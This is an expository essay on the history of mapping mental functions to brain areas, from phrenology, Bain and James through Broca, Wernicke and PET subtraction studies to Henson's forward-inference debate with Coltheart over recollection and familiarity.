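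The complaint is not quite fair to Combe, because his organ of Benevolence only supplied compassion, while other organs did the perceiving and reasoning. But the organ of Benevolence would still have to respond to distress and not to laughter, and Combe did not explain how it could do this without a homunculus inside it to judge which was which.

Explaining a mind by little men inside it can still be useful if each is less capable than the whole person. In a large post office, one clerk may read only the name of the town and another only the street, yet the office gets the letter to the right house. We make progress if we can then explain each clerk's task by still simpler ones. Lange's objection succeeds because most of the phrenologists' faculties are nearly as capable as the person they are supposed to explain.

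Language is a harder case than James made it seem. In the same chapter he describes the loss of speech that Broca had traced to injury of one small area of the brain. The patient can still move his tongue and lips, laugh, cry and sing, and he may be painfully aware of his mistakes. If language needed an entire brain in miniature, it would be surprising that so small an injury could take away speech. James answered that the area sends out the impulses for speech movements, which are only one of the things a speaker needs. Some other patients cannot write, and some can write but cannot read what they have written. The evidence from injuries therefore supports dividing language into parts, but it also shows that a complicated ability can depend heavily on one place.

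James asked the phrenologists for mental elements, although he did not think that thoughts are made of any. In his preface he rejected "Elementary Units of Consciousness" and proposed to treat each passing thought as a whole. He found the associationists' elements, ideas of sensation and of movement, useful for his account of the brain, but warned that he would criticise them later. If he was right that thoughts have no elements, the science of mind and brain can match only whole thoughts with brain states, and he more or less accepted this. His criticism of philoprogenitiveness still holds, because it requires only that the love of children depend on several conditions that researchers could study separately.

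### The phrenologists' tests

The phrenologists thought the philosophers had failed to find the basic powers. Spurzheim, in *A View of the Philosophical Principles of Phrenology* (1825), argued that perception, memory, judgement and imagination are only ways the real faculties act. A person with a strong faculty of Tune, for instance, would perceive tunes, remember them and imagine new ones. Like Gall, he wanted psychologists to identify special faculties one at a time, as naturalists identify species.

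Spurzheim said the same about the will, arguing that a single power could not make us love both ourselves and our neighbours, or enjoy both destroying things and preserving them. Bain held that there is one will, which serves whichever feeling is uppermost. The physiologist William Carpenter went further and argued that each faculty is a way in which the whole mind may act. The Encyclopaedia Britannica's article *Phrenology* (1860) reports his comparison with a steam locomotive, which can use all its power to go either forwards or backwards. The comparison defeats Spurzheim's argument about the will because it shows that opposite effects can have the same source, though it does not show that the mind is a single power.

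To identify primary faculties without analysing them into parts, Spurzheim and Combe looked for faculties that could vary independently. A faculty counted as primary if it could be strong in someone whose other faculties were weak, if it developed at a different age from the others, if children could inherit it by itself, and if disease could affect or spare it alone. The evidence in *Phrenology* is of this kind, for example that children observe long before they reflect, that they fear and love before they venerate, and that some people with severe mental disabilities do one thing remarkably well.

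The evidence about inheritance was poor. The article mentions talented families in which one member excels at mathematics, another at poetry and a third at music. If children inherited each talent separately, we should expect the same talent to recur in a family. Different talents in one family look more like evidence for a general ability, or for a good education.

A more serious problem is that a compound ability, such as reading, can pass these tests. Children learn to read some years after they learn to talk. Difficulty with reading runs in families and affects many people who are clever in other ways, and James describes how an injury can remove the ability to read but leave the ability to write. Reading therefore passes the tests of development, inheritance and disease. But it involves sight, memory and knowledge of language, and it can hardly be one of the mind's original powers, because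 people invented writing only about five thousand years ago and most could not read until recently.

A simple power might also fail the tests. Bain believed we have one general power of retaining what we learn, whatever the subject. If he was right, an illness that damaged this power would harm a patient's memory for tunes, colours and numbers at once, and a phrenologist would record several diseased organs.

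Bain and the phrenologists differed on this point in explaining people who learn everything easily. Bain attributed their ability to great general retentiveness, but acknowledged that a phrenologist would attribute it to large organs of Tune, Time, Colour, Number and so on. A single gifted learner fits either account. Deciding between them would require testing many people in many subjects to see whether those who learn tunes quickly also tend to learn numbers quickly. Bain had no such results, and said only that his own view took better account of the known facts.

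The tests therefore do not show which faculties are simple, but they may be a better guide to organs than simplicity is. Localisation requires only that an ability depend on a particular part of the brain more than other abilities do. If injury to that part regularly takes away the ability and spares the rest, this requirement is met, whether or not the ability is a compound.

### Where Bain's elements came from

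Bain said that we find the elements of mind mainly by examining ourselves. We tell our sensations, emotions and ideas apart, group those that are alike, and find out which appear simple. Young objects that Bain took his elements from introspection and the theory of association, without observing how people behave or examining brains. Bain claimed to study the emotions by the method of natural history, but according to Young, his sources were the writings of philosophers, the biographies of famous men and his own experience.

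Bain's list of thirteen basic emotions includes wonder, the love of power, the excitement of pursuit and the enjoyment of fine art. If the love of children is too complicated to be an element, it is hard to see how the enjoyment of fine art could be one. Bain admitted that he lacked the sure basis for classifying the emotions that he had for classifying the senses.

Bain was more confident about the intellect, where he claimed to have done away with faculties altogether. He replaced them with three properties: noticing difference, noticing likeness, and retaining impressions. Young points out that when Bain described actual people he treated these as three faculties, and that retentiveness is much the same as the medieval faculty of memory. Young also thinks that the characters Bain built from his elements lack the substance of real people. The book sold slowly, and Bain's later writings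 do not mention it.

These criticisms weaken Bain's list of elements more than his requirement that faculties be elements. A chemist can be wrong about which substances are elements and still be right that brass is a mixture. But Bain used his list to decide which of the phrenologists' faculties to keep. Because his list had little better support than theirs, his reasons for rejecting Form and Size are weak. The criticisms don't affect his complaint about Firmness and Combativeness, which depends only on what the phrenologists wrote.

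### What "simple" can mean

A mental state may be simple in experience, meaning that we notice no parts in it when we attend to it. Bain could find this kind of simplicity by self-examination, but it is little help in looking for organs, because how an experience feels does not tell us how many parts of the brain produced it. Mill had pointed out in *A System of Logic* that when the colours of the spectrum follow one another fast enough, we see white and cannot find the other colours in it. Similarly, a mother may feel a single pang of love for her child, although a great deal had to happen in her brain first.

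A process may also be simple in its causes, meaning that no part of it can be changed or removed without affecting the rest. The phrenologists' tests were crude attempts to find processes that could vary by themselves, which is part of what this kind of simplicity requires. But introspection cannot reveal it, so a critic who has this meaning in mind must learn what the elements are partly from injuries and illnesses, and cannot list them first and then use the list to judge the map of the brain. Requiring a faculty to be simple in this sense is also too strict. The heart's function is to pump blood, which takes muscle, valves and a regular rhythm, each of which can go wrong by itself. If the heart can have a function made up of several processes, a part of the brain presumably can too.

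Finally, a function may be simple in explanation, meaning that we can describe it without assuming the ability we set out to explain. Lange's horse fails this test, and so does an organ whose only described function is to make us love children. The function has to be simpler than the ability but need not be the simplest thing in the mind, which is why James could use the argument without believing in mental atoms. This standard supports a weaker form of the elements objection than Bain's. A phrenologist who had found a real organ of philoprogenitiveness would still have to explain how it works in order to explain why anyone loves children.

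Bain's retentiveness also fails by this standard, because it amounts to saying that some people learn well because they retain well. James asked anyone who explains remembering by a faculty of memory to say why it keeps yesterday's events better than last year's, why it loses proper names sooner than abstract ones, and why exhaustion weakens it when a fever can bring back things forgotten long ago. The associationists could answer some such questions. They could say that we easily remember things we have met many times because each occasion gives us other ideas that can remind us of them. But association does not explain the effects of fever, exhaustion or old age, and James thought that psychologists have to study the brain to explain these.

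## Mapping simple operations instead of faculties

Bain and James both supposed that different parts of the brain do different work. When Bain was a student, most physiologists doubted that this was true of the cerebral hemispheres, the large folded mass at the top of the brain, because Flourens's experiments seemed to show that they act as a whole. The scientists who proved Flourens wrong looked for places that serve much simpler functions than phrenological faculties such as benevolence or caution. These functions included moving a leg and recognising the sound of a word. A century later, psychologists used brain scanners to look for the places that serve the separate steps of reading a word aloud.

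### Flourens and the undivided mind

Besides the cerebellum, which he connected with movement, Flourens removed three parts of the brain. An animal went blind without the *tubercula quadrigemina*, small swellings at the top of the brainstem, and it stopped breathing without the medulla oblongata, at the base of the brain. Without the cerebral hemispheres it lost its understanding and, according to Flourens, nothing else. A pigeon without them would fly if thrown into the air and swallow food placed in its beak, but it did nothing of its own accord.

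Flourens therefore accepted that the brain has four organs with different functions. He then cut away the hemispheres slice by slice to see whether the understanding had parts too. He could take a large slice from the front, back, top or side without destroying the animal's intelligence. As he cut further, its intelligence gradually weakened, and beyond a certain point it vanished. Perception, judgement and will disappeared together, so he concluded that the understanding is a single thing that uses the whole of the hemispheres.

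These experiments were a serious problem for phrenology, since a deep cut at the back of the head should have destroyed the love of offspring and spared the organs at the front. They were weaker evidence for an undivided mind. A pigeon that ignores a grain of corn may not see it, may not recognise it as food or may not want it, and Flourens had few ways of telling which. He was also looking for perception, judgement and will, and almost anything a pigeon does involves all three. If he had destroyed an operation that only a few kinds of behaviour need, he might not have noticed. He also had philosophical reasons to welcome the result. He dedicated his book to the memory of Descartes, who had taught that the mind has no parts.

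### Speech, movements and word images

In April 1861 Broca examined a dying patient named Leborgne, who for years had answered almost every question with the syllable "tan". Leborgne could move his tongue and lips, and he made himself understood with gestures. Broca concluded that Leborgne still had the general faculty of language, the ability to connect ideas with signs, and had lost only the faculty of articulate speech. Broca thought this faculty might be a memory of how to make the movements that produce words. After Leborgne died, Broca found damage centred on the lowest fold of the left frontal lobe. He soon found damage to the same area in another patient, who could say only a handful of words.

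In the same year, Bain wrote in his book on character that it would be extremely interesting to find where in the brain the impulses to voluntary movement begin. He added that phrenology had not even offered a plausible guess. But Bain did not pursue the idea, and Young notes that Bain's textbook followed Flourens until 1868 in denying that anyone could excite the hemispheres.

In 1870, Fritsch and Hitzig applied weak electric currents to the exposed brains of dogs. At certain points towards the front, the current made muscles contract on the opposite side of the body. Stimulating different points moved the neck, the foreleg, the hind leg and the face. When they removed the foreleg area, the dog could still walk but put its paw down clumsily. They had located areas that control groups of muscles, but they went on to suggest, with little support from these experiments, that some mental functions,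 and perhaps all, depend on limited centres in the brain's surface.

Ferrier applied an alternating current for longer and produced movements in monkeys that looked purposeful, such as reaching and grasping. He also searched for centres of sensation by destroying parts of the surface. After he destroyed the angular gyrus on both sides in one monkey, it drank eagerly from a cup of tea that touched its lips, but could not find the cup when Ferrier took it away. He inferred that the monkey still wanted the tea but could not see it, and that the angular gyrus was the centre of sight. This was a better test than watching whether a pigeon would peck, but Ferrier had mislocated the centre of sight. Bechtel recounts in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* that Hermann Munk studied animals with damage to the occipital lobe, further back, and placed basic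 visual processes there. Ferrier had probably cut the nerve fibres that pass beneath the angular gyrus on their way to the occipital lobe.

In 1874, Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but used the wrong words and understood little of what they heard. He linked these symptoms to damage to the upper part of the left temporal lobe, near where signals from the ear arrive. In his theory, this area holds sound images (memories of how words sound), Broca's area holds images of the movements for saying them, and bundles of nerve fibres connect the two. When a child learns to repeat "dog", the sound image of the word calls up the movement image. Wernicke deduced that a patient with damage only to the connecting fibres should understand speech and talk fluently but choose the wrong words, because the sound images could no longer guide the patient's speech. Doctors later described such patients,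 who have particular difficulty repeating what they hear.

Wernicke held that only the most elementary functions have their own places in the brain, namely sense impressions, movements and the images that they leave behind. He thought that anything more complicated, such as thinking or having a concept, depends on connections between many places. His theory therefore has no organ of language. This comes close to what Bain and James demanded, although a word image is not obviously simple. We recognise the word "dog" whether a child or a man says it, and whether it is whispered or shouted, so the image cannot be a plain record of a sound.

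The elements came from psychology, not from the experiments. Young reports that Ferrier and Jackson most often credited their psychology to Bain and the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who explained the mind by the association of sensations and movements. The physiologists were looking for what this psychology led them to expect. Bain himself showed little interest in what they found. The new edition of *The Emotions and the Will* that he published in 1875 mentioned neither Fritsch and Hitzig nor Ferrier, whereas Carpenter had delayed a finished book to add an appendix on Ferrier's results.

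### Locating damage and locating speech

The London neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned in 1874 that locating the damage that destroys speech does not locate speech itself. An injury shows what the rest of the brain cannot do without the injured part, but not what that part did when healthy. A car with a broken fuel pipe stops, even though the pipe does not turn the wheels. Jackson also noticed that some speechless patients could swear when annoyed but could not repeat the oath when asked. The rest of the brain could still produce the word, so the damage could not simply have destroyed a store of words.

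Broca may have made a mistake similar to Ferrier's about sight. He preserved Leborgne's brain without dissecting it, and when Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned it in 2007, they found damage far below the surface, including in fibres that connect distant regions. Leborgne may have lost his speech partly because these regions could no longer communicate. Electrical stimulation has a similar weakness, since a current applied at one point can produce a movement by activating another part connected to it.

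Few scientists after Munk denied that movement and basic sensation have definite places in the brain, but Flourens's view survived for the rest of the hemispheres. According to Bechtel, in 1950 the American psychologist Karl Lashley still held that memory and other higher functions depend on large general areas, where performance falls in proportion to the tissue lost. To answer him, researchers needed to find separate places for operations less obvious than seeing or moving, preferably in healthy people.

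### Subtracting one task from another

Positron emission tomography, or PET, made this possible. Researchers inject a person with a slightly radioactive liquid, usually water containing an unstable form of oxygen. More of it reaches the parts of the brain where nerve cells are more active, because blood flow rises there. When one of the unstable atoms decays, it gives off a positron, which meets an electron and produces two photons that travel in opposite directions. If crystals on opposite sides of the head detect two photons at almost the same moment, the scanner treats them as a pair. A computer uses many such pairs to work out where the liquid has gone.

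A single scan of someone reading shows little about reading, because the whole brain is active even when a person is resting. Smith and Jonides (1997) explain that researchers have to compare conditions to see a change in mental function, and have usually done this by subtraction. The idea goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, who in the 1860s timed people as they repeated syllables. They answered faster when they knew which syllable was coming than when it could be any of several, and Donders took the difference as the time needed to tell the syllables apart and choose an answer.

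With a scanner, researchers subtract blood flow instead of time:

1. They choose two tasks that, according to their theory, require the same operations except that one task includes an extra operation.
2. They scan people doing each task.
3. At every point in the brain, they subtract the blood flow during the simpler task from the blood flow during the fuller one, and average the differences across people.
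4. They assign the extra operation to the places where the average difference is too large to be a matter of chance.

Petersen, Fox and colleagues (1988), in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*, used this method with four tasks. People looked at a small mark on a screen, looked at or listened to nouns without responding, repeated the nouns aloud, and said a verb that went with each noun, such as "eat" for "cake". The researchers subtracted the brain activity measured during each task from the activity measured during the next.

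| Subtraction | What the fuller task was supposed to add | Main areas that remained |
|---|---|---|
| nouns without a response, minus looking at the mark | taking in a word by eye or ear | for seen words, visual areas at the back of the brain; for heard words, auditory areas and the left temporoparietal cortex |
| repeating nouns, minus nouns without a response | planning and making the sounds of speech | motor and premotor areas, and the left insula, a fold hidden beneath the side of the brain |
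| saying a verb, minus repeating nouns | finding a related word and choosing it as the answer | left prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, near the midline |

Hearing words activated a temporoparietal area that seeing them did not. Petersen and colleagues took their results as support for "multiple, parallel routes" between areas that process the look, sound, pronunciation and meaning of words. On this account, a reader can get from a printed word to its meaning without first turning it into a sound.

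Mapping operations to regions takes more than the subtractions. *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years of PET* lists seven functions that the 1988 researchers assigned to regions, and attributes the assignments to the results together with "other deductions". To produce a verb for "cake", for example, a person has to think of what one does with a cake, find the word for it and choose that word over others. The researchers assigned these operations to the lower left prefrontal cortex, the upper prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. But one subtraction cannot show which area performs which operation, because the verb task includes all three and the repetition task is supposed to include none. Petersen, Fox and colleagues, in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, described the further areas more cautiously as active in tasks with "semantic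 or attentional demands".

### Operations with places and tasks without them

*Localization of cognitive operations in the human brain* (Posner, Petersen, Fox and Raichle, 1988) proposes that the brain has definite places for elementary operations "of the kind posited by cognitive theories", and that a task such as reading combines many of them. On this view, researchers may be able to find the place that recognises written words, but looking for the place where reading happens makes as little sense as James thought it did to look for the organ of language.

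Posner's work on attention shows how small he thought these operations were. In a typical experiment, a person looks at the centre of a screen, between two boxes. One box brightens, then a star appears in one of the boxes, and the person presses a key. People respond faster if the star appears in the box that just brightened, even if they do not move their eyes, so their attention must have moved there first. Posner divided this shift into three operations: disengaging attention from its current place, moving it, and engaging it at the new one.

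Posner then tested patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the parietal lobe on one side were slow when their attention was on the same side as the damage and the star appeared on the other. Patients with midbrain damage were slow to shift attention in either direction, and those with damage to part of the thalamus had trouble engaging it at the new place. Posner assigned disengaging, moving and engaging attention to these three areas respectively. He had divided attention, one of the philosophers' general powers, into operations that different injuries impaired.

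### Whether a step can be added by itself

Subtracting one task from another measures the extra operation only if adding that operation leaves all the others unchanged. This assumption, called pure insertion, is doubtful even for simple tasks. Someone thinking of a verb for "cake" may pay more attention to the noun's meaning than someone who only repeats it, and may prepare to speak at a different moment. The subtraction would then include changes in reading and speaking as well as whatever is needed to find the verb.

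Raichle, Fiez and colleagues, in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, provided evidence that this happens. They scanned people producing verbs for a new list of nouns, then scanned them again after less than 15 minutes of practice with the same list. With a new list, the left prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate were active, as in the earlier experiments, but areas in and around the insula were less active than when people repeated nouns. After practice this pattern reversed, and the activity was much like that for repetition. A new list of nouns brought back the original pattern. So producing an unfamiliar verb does not seem to involve everything that repeating a noun does, plus something extra. The 1988 analysis reported only increases in blood flow, so it could not have revealed such a drop.

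Donders's method had run into the same objection in the nineteenth century. In the 1960s Saul Sternberg avoided it by keeping the task the same and varying its difficulty in several ways at once. For example, people memorise a short list of digits and then decide whether a digit on a screen was in it. The experimenter can blur the digit or lengthen the list. If blurring adds the same delay however long the list is, this suggests that recognising the digit and searching the list are separate stages. In *Separate Modifiability, Mental Modules, and the Use of Pure and Composite Measures*, Sternberg distinguishes this way of breaking down a process from comparing tasks.

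Brain researchers adopted a related plan, the factorial design, in which they scan people under all four combinations of two operations being present or absent. Suppose blood flow at some point in the brain is 50 units when people neither recognise an object nor retrieve a name, 54 when they only recognise an object, and 53 when they only retrieve a name. If pure insertion holds, doing both should give 57. If the scanner shows 62, there is an interaction of (62 − 54) − (53 − 50) = 5 units, which occurs only when the two operations are combined. Researchers who had compared only recognising with recognising and naming would have found a difference of 8 and attributed all of it to naming.

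In 1996 Karl Friston and colleagues used a factorial design in which people saw either objects or coloured shapes, and either named them or just said "yes". In part of the left temporal lobe, the effect of seeing an object depended on whether people were also retrieving names. A factorial design can therefore detect a failure of pure insertion that subtraction would hide. Researchers must still decide beforehand which operations to combine. If "retrieving a name" is really two operations, or half of one, the results may not reveal the mistake, because all four conditions will still produce measurements and the effects may even be additive.

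### Where the list of operations came from

Researchers took most of their list of operations from experimental psychology. According to a biographical note from the Society for Neuroscience, Posner began by using reaction times to measure mental operations, started to study patients in 1979, and then used imaging to test the resulting ideas. He had found, for instance, that people take slightly longer to recognise "A" and "a" as the same letter than "A" and "A", and inferred that finding a letter's name is a separate step from recognising its shape. Linguists already distinguished the sound of a word from its meaning. As with Wernicke, the psychological distinctions came before the brain map, but psychologists had tested some of them by experiment instead of relying on introspection.

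The imaging experiments tested whether the brain has an area for word forms, and where it is, but they took for granted that "semantic association" is a good name for an operation and could not easily have shown otherwise. According to *The current state of the art in imaging thoughts*, every PET experiment ends with a difference image that has one or more hot spots. If so, a hot spot is poor evidence that the researchers have divided the mind correctly, because almost any two tasks that differ enough will produce one. *Terra Cognita* makes the broader complaint that this literature "begins and ends" with the hypothesis that parts of the brain have dedicated functions.

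One way to test the name given to an area's operation is to see whether the area also responds when a different task requires that operation. To test this for meaning, the 1988 researchers asked people to watch for dangerous animals in a list of words, a task that requires no verbs or speech, and the left prefrontal area was active again. Tests for the sounds of words gave less consistent results. When Petersen and colleagues asked people whether two printed words rhymed, the left temporoparietal area was active. But when Justine Sergent and colleagues asked in 1992 whether the name of a letter contained the sound "ee", the activity was further forward in the temporal lobe. Either the two tasks use different operations, or "processing sounds" covers more than one operation.

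Another test is to change the control task. Seen words may activate an area only because they are more visually complex than the small mark they are compared with. *Brain regions activated by the passive processing of visually- and auditorially-presented words* therefore said only that some of the areas "may be" working at the level of words. In a later experiment, Petersen and colleagues showed people real words, invented words that followed English spelling, strings of consonants, and shapes that looked like letters. A visual area on the left responded to the real and invented words but not to the consonants or shapes. This ruled out visual complexity alone as the explanation. But the area did not distinguish real words from invented ones, which suggested that it responds to familiar spelling.

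The name "semantic" for the left prefrontal area met a similar challenge. Gabrieli, Poldrack and Desmond, in *The role of left prefrontal cortex in language and memory*, pointed out that the tasks about meaning had always been harder than the tasks researchers compared them with, so the activity might have come from effort. Gabrieli and his colleagues therefore compared judging meaning with a harder task, deciding whether the first and last letters of a word were in alphabetical order. The area was still more active when people judged meaning. This is a good reason to reject "effort" as the name of the function, though the area might still do something more general that judging meaning requires, such as choosing between competing answers.

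These tests improved the names one at a time, but researchers often still treated the list as settled. *Dissecting the functional anatomy of auditory word repetition* (2014) fixed ten processing functions in advance and took their predicted areas from a review of hundreds of earlier studies. The researchers used a factorial design and discussed unexpected activity, but they judged each comparison by whether it supported the predicted areas. If an area had failed to respond, they could have assigned its function to another area and kept all ten functions.

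Posner's three operations of attention show why the list of operations also needs testing. In 1994 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues built a computer model in which units for the left and right sides of space compete for attention by inhibiting each other. No component of the model is dedicated to disengaging attention. When they damaged the units for one side, the model, like patients with parietal damage, was slow to shift attention to that side after the other side had captured it. The patients' slowness could therefore come from damage to a disengaging operation, as Posner's theory holds, or from weak competition by the damaged side, with no disengaging operation to locate.

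## Whether location can decide between psychological theories

In 1891 Bain complained that localising experiments such as Ferrier's had so far added nothing to psychology. He added, in a passage that Young quotes, that a psychologist who held strictly to introspection would not mention them at all. Bain himself was less strict, and the 1894 edition of his textbook had a chapter that covered them, though he left W. Leslie Mackenzie to write it.

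A century later, some philosophers and psychologists made a similar complaint about brain scanners. They asked whether knowing where a process takes place, even if a scanner could show this exactly, would ever be a reason to prefer one theory of the mind to another. They thought that experiments on behaviour could show how the mind works, so they were not defending introspection. Their complaint also did not rely on the older argument that someone must classify the faculties before anyone can find their organs.

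### Fodor and Coltheart

In *Why, why, does everyone go on so about the brain?*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1999) recalls a dinner after he lectured at a brain-imaging centre. He kept asking how the neuroscientists decided which tasks were worth mapping, but they didn't seem to care much. He compares the mind to a car engine. Learning that the carburettor mixes petrol with air helps explain how the engine works, but learning where the carburettor sits does not improve the explanation.

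This drew on an argument from multiple realisation, which Fodor and Hilary Putnam had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. People can pay a debt with coins, a cheque or a bank transfer. These have almost nothing physical in common, so an economist can study payments without studying metal or paper. Similarly, if different physical systems can carry out the same mental process in the same way, a psychologist can study the process without studying the brain.

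Max Coltheart, an Australian psychologist known for his work on reading, drew the conclusion for brain imaging. In a passage that PsyBlog's *Can Cognitive Neuroscience Tell Us Anything About the Mind?* (2007) quotes, he wrote in 2004 that no facts about brain activity could confirm or refute a model of how the mind processes information. The argument runs as follows:

1. A psychological theory states which processes take place, and in what order, but not where in the brain they take place.
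2. The same processes could take place in another part of the brain, or in something other than a brain.
3. A finding about location therefore neither supports nor contradicts the theory unless we add an assumption that links processes to places.
4. We have no good reason to accept any such assumption.
5. Location therefore cannot decide between psychological theories.

Most theories in cognitive psychology fit the description in the first step, and they do need a linking assumption. Some theories don't fit it, such as Wernicke's theory of speech, which was about both the mind and the brain. He used it to predict what damage to particular nerve fibres would do.

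Other kinds of evidence also need an assumption to link them to a theory, however. A theory of memory does not mention milliseconds either. Donders could use response times as evidence about mental operations only because he assumed that an extra operation takes extra time. The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, which multiple realisation does little to support. A process that occurs in one part of my brain might occur elsewhere in an octopus, but it doesn't follow that it moves around in my brain during an hour in a scanner.

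In *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, Coltheart (2006) asked whether any imaging study had yet distinguished between two competing psychological theories. For the sake of argument, he accepted an assumption linking psychological processes to the brain. He examined other researchers' examples, found fault with each, and concluded that no study had done so. Most of the psychologists and neuroscientists who replied to him disagreed.

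### What a difference in location can show

Many of Coltheart's examples came from Richard Henson, a psychologist in Cambridge. Henson's *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005) treats brain activity as another measure, alongside the speed and accuracy of people's answers. Suppose that two experimental conditions involve different processes according to one theory, but only different amounts of the same process according to another. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain, Henson argues, they probably differ in at least one process, which favours the first theory. He later named this "forward inference". It runs in the opposite direction to reverse inference, in which a researcher infers from activity in a certain region that a particular process occurred.

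Fodor's car engine can illustrate the point. Suppose two mechanics disagree about whether the fuel and the cooling water share a pump or have separate ones. Finding one pump on the fuel line and another beside the radiator would settle the matter, although the pumps' positions would not explain how either works.

Forward inference depends on the assumption that, within one experiment, the same psychological process does not produce different patterns of brain activity. Henson (2006), in a reply to Coltheart, calls this linking assumption the weak form of systematicity. Under the strong form, each process corresponds to one particular set of active regions and each set to one process, so we could infer the process from the regions. Forward inference does not need the strong form, so the researcher does not have to know what any region does, or even which regions will differ in activity.

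### One memory process or two

Henson's main example is how we recognise things. You may see a man at a bus stop and be sure you have met him, but have no idea where. A minute later you may remember that he repaired your boiler. Psychologists use "familiarity" for the feeling of having met him before and "recollection" for the retrieval of details about the meeting.

Dual-process theories hold that recollection and familiarity are different kinds of memory. Single-process theories hold that everything we see evokes a memory signal, which is stronger on average for things we have met before. On this view, we say we "know" a thing when the signal passes one threshold and "remember" it when the signal passes a higher one. Behavioural experiments have not settled the dispute. If a drug or a distraction affects "remember" answers but not "know" answers, a dual-process theorist can say that it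 affects only recollection, and a single-process theorist can usually reproduce the result with one kind of strength and two thresholds.

In 1999 Henson and his colleagues scanned 11 people during a memory test using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. The participants studied a list of words and then saw these words mixed with new ones. For each word they said whether they remembered something specific about seeing it, just knew that they had seen it, or thought it was new. The posterior cingulate, near the midline towards the back of the brain, was more active for "remember" than for "know", and an area on the right side of the frontal lobe showed the reverse. Both areas were more active for at least one of these answers than for words correctly called new.

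Invented numbers make it easier to see why this pattern is a problem for the single-process theory:

| Area | New | Know | Remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| posterior cingulate | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| right frontal | 10 | 15 | 12 |

Suppose that memory strength alone drives both areas, and that each area's activity steadily rises or steadily falls as strength increases. The first row then implies that "know" words fall between "new" and "remember" words in strength, while the second row implies that "remember" words fall between the other two. These cannot both be true, so something besides strength must differ between the conditions.

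Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, explains why weaker results are not enough. Researchers often report that one area passed a statistical threshold in one condition and a second area passed it in the other. But an area that misses the threshold may still have been active. A reliable crossover between the two areas is better evidence, but a single process could produce this pattern by raising activity in one area and lowering it in the other. Henson therefore also requires activity in both areas to change in the same direction relative to a third condition, as it does in both rows of the table. The argument depends only on the order of the numbers within each row, so blood flow can respond more strongly in one area than in the other without affecting it. Henson admitted that few imaging studies had reported enough to meet these criteria.

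### How a single-process theorist can answer

A defender of the single-process theory can reject the assumption that frontal activity rises or falls steadily with memory strength. When a word seems vaguely familiar, its strength is close to the threshold for deciding that it has been seen before, so people may stop to check. A very strong or very weak memory needs no checking. If the frontal area does the checking, it should be most active at middling strengths, where most "know" answers come from.

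Henson's group tested this explanation in 2000 by asking people how confident they were that each word was old or new. If frontal activity followed memory strength, it should have risen or fallen steadily from "confident new" through the two unsure answers to "confident old". Instead, it was greatest when people were unsure, whether they said old or new. The posterior cingulate was still most active when they were confident that a word was old. A single kind of memory strength plus a checking process could therefore explain both experiments.

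Coltheart took this as a reason to deny that the 1999 results had decided anything. Henson replied that the single-process theory had survived only by becoming a different theory, with two processes, one of them specific to memory. He is right that the original theory did not mention checking. But the dispute was about how many kinds of memory people use, and the new theory still has only one kind. The 1999 results show that "remember" and "know" answers differ in some process, but not whether it is a memory process. Henson conceded that the 1999 study was not designed to test the two theories, and that he had applied it to the dispute afterwards.

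Later researchers tried to remove the effects of deciding and checking. Henson's reply mentions experiments that connected familiarity with the perirhinal cortex, on the inner underside of the temporal lobe, and recollection with the neighbouring hippocampus and parts of the parietal lobe. *Material Specificity Drives Medial Temporal Lobe Familiarity But Not Hippocampal Recollection* describes an objection from Squire, Wixted and others that memories of recollected items are usually stronger than memories of merely familiar ones. The hippocampus might therefore respond to memory strength and have no special connection with recollection, which would again fit a single-process theory.

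In 2013 Bernhard Staresina, Henson and others analysed electrical recordings from inside the hippocampus and perirhinal cortex of surgical patients. They used state-trace analysis, which plots one area's activity against the other's for every condition. If a single quantity drives both areas, and each area's activity rises or falls steadily with it, the points must lie on one steadily rising or falling curve. The points in the table above do not lie on such a curve. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Scientific Background*, a summary of the work of Henson's group, this was the first "definitive evidence" that the two areas together support more than one memory process. The same page describes the group's fMRI evidence for recollection and familiarity as "far from conclusive".

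### Whether behaviour does any better

Coltheart also named two disputes that he thought behavioural evidence had decided. One was whether readers turn the letters of a word into sounds all at once or partly from left to right. When a word is spelled irregularly, the time people take to read it aloud depends on where in the word the irregularity comes, which suggests that they work from left to right. Henson answered that Marco Zorzi had reproduced this result with a computer model that converts all the letters at once.

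The other dispute was about whether people need to know what an irregular word such as "yacht" means in order to read it aloud correctly. Coltheart cited four patients who understood meanings poorly but read such words normally. Henson cited a study of 48 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. Patients who had lost more of this knowledge read irregular words worse. Three patients read normally at first, but their reading also deteriorated as the disease advanced.

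Henson did not claim that the first dispute had gone the other way, but he thought the evidence from patients in the second favoured the theory Coltheart had rejected. More broadly, he argued that a single set of data hardly ever refutes a psychological theory, and that theories prevail when many sets support them. This answers the demand for one decisive imaging study well, but it does not show that imaging has contributed much. In the same year, Henson listed whether imaging had produced any progress in cognitive theory as a question for further research.

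### Double dissociation

Brain damage can also provide evidence that two abilities depend on different processes. Suppose one patient can no longer recollect details but still finds things familiar. Both abilities might depend on the same damaged process, with recollection harder because it needs more from that process. If a second patient can still recollect details but no longer finds things familiar, difficulty alone cannot explain both cases. Psychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

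A double dissociation shows that two abilities can break down separately, and psychologists can establish this without knowing where the damage is. This is why even a sceptic of brain maps like Coltheart could use evidence from patients. But psychologists must assume that the damage has removed something from a normal mind, and that the patient has not developed a new way of doing the task. Even then, the result does not show that each ability has its own part of the system. In 1995 David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read words through their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, although neither set was dedicated to either type of word.

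Patients who lose only familiarity are rarer than patients who lose only recollection. In *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, Yonelinas (2025) describes one such patient, NB, whom he and his colleagues identified. Surgeons had removed NB's left perirhinal cortex to treat epilepsy but spared the hippocampus. Patients whose hearts had stopped for a time, and who probably had damage mainly to the hippocampus, showed the opposite pattern.

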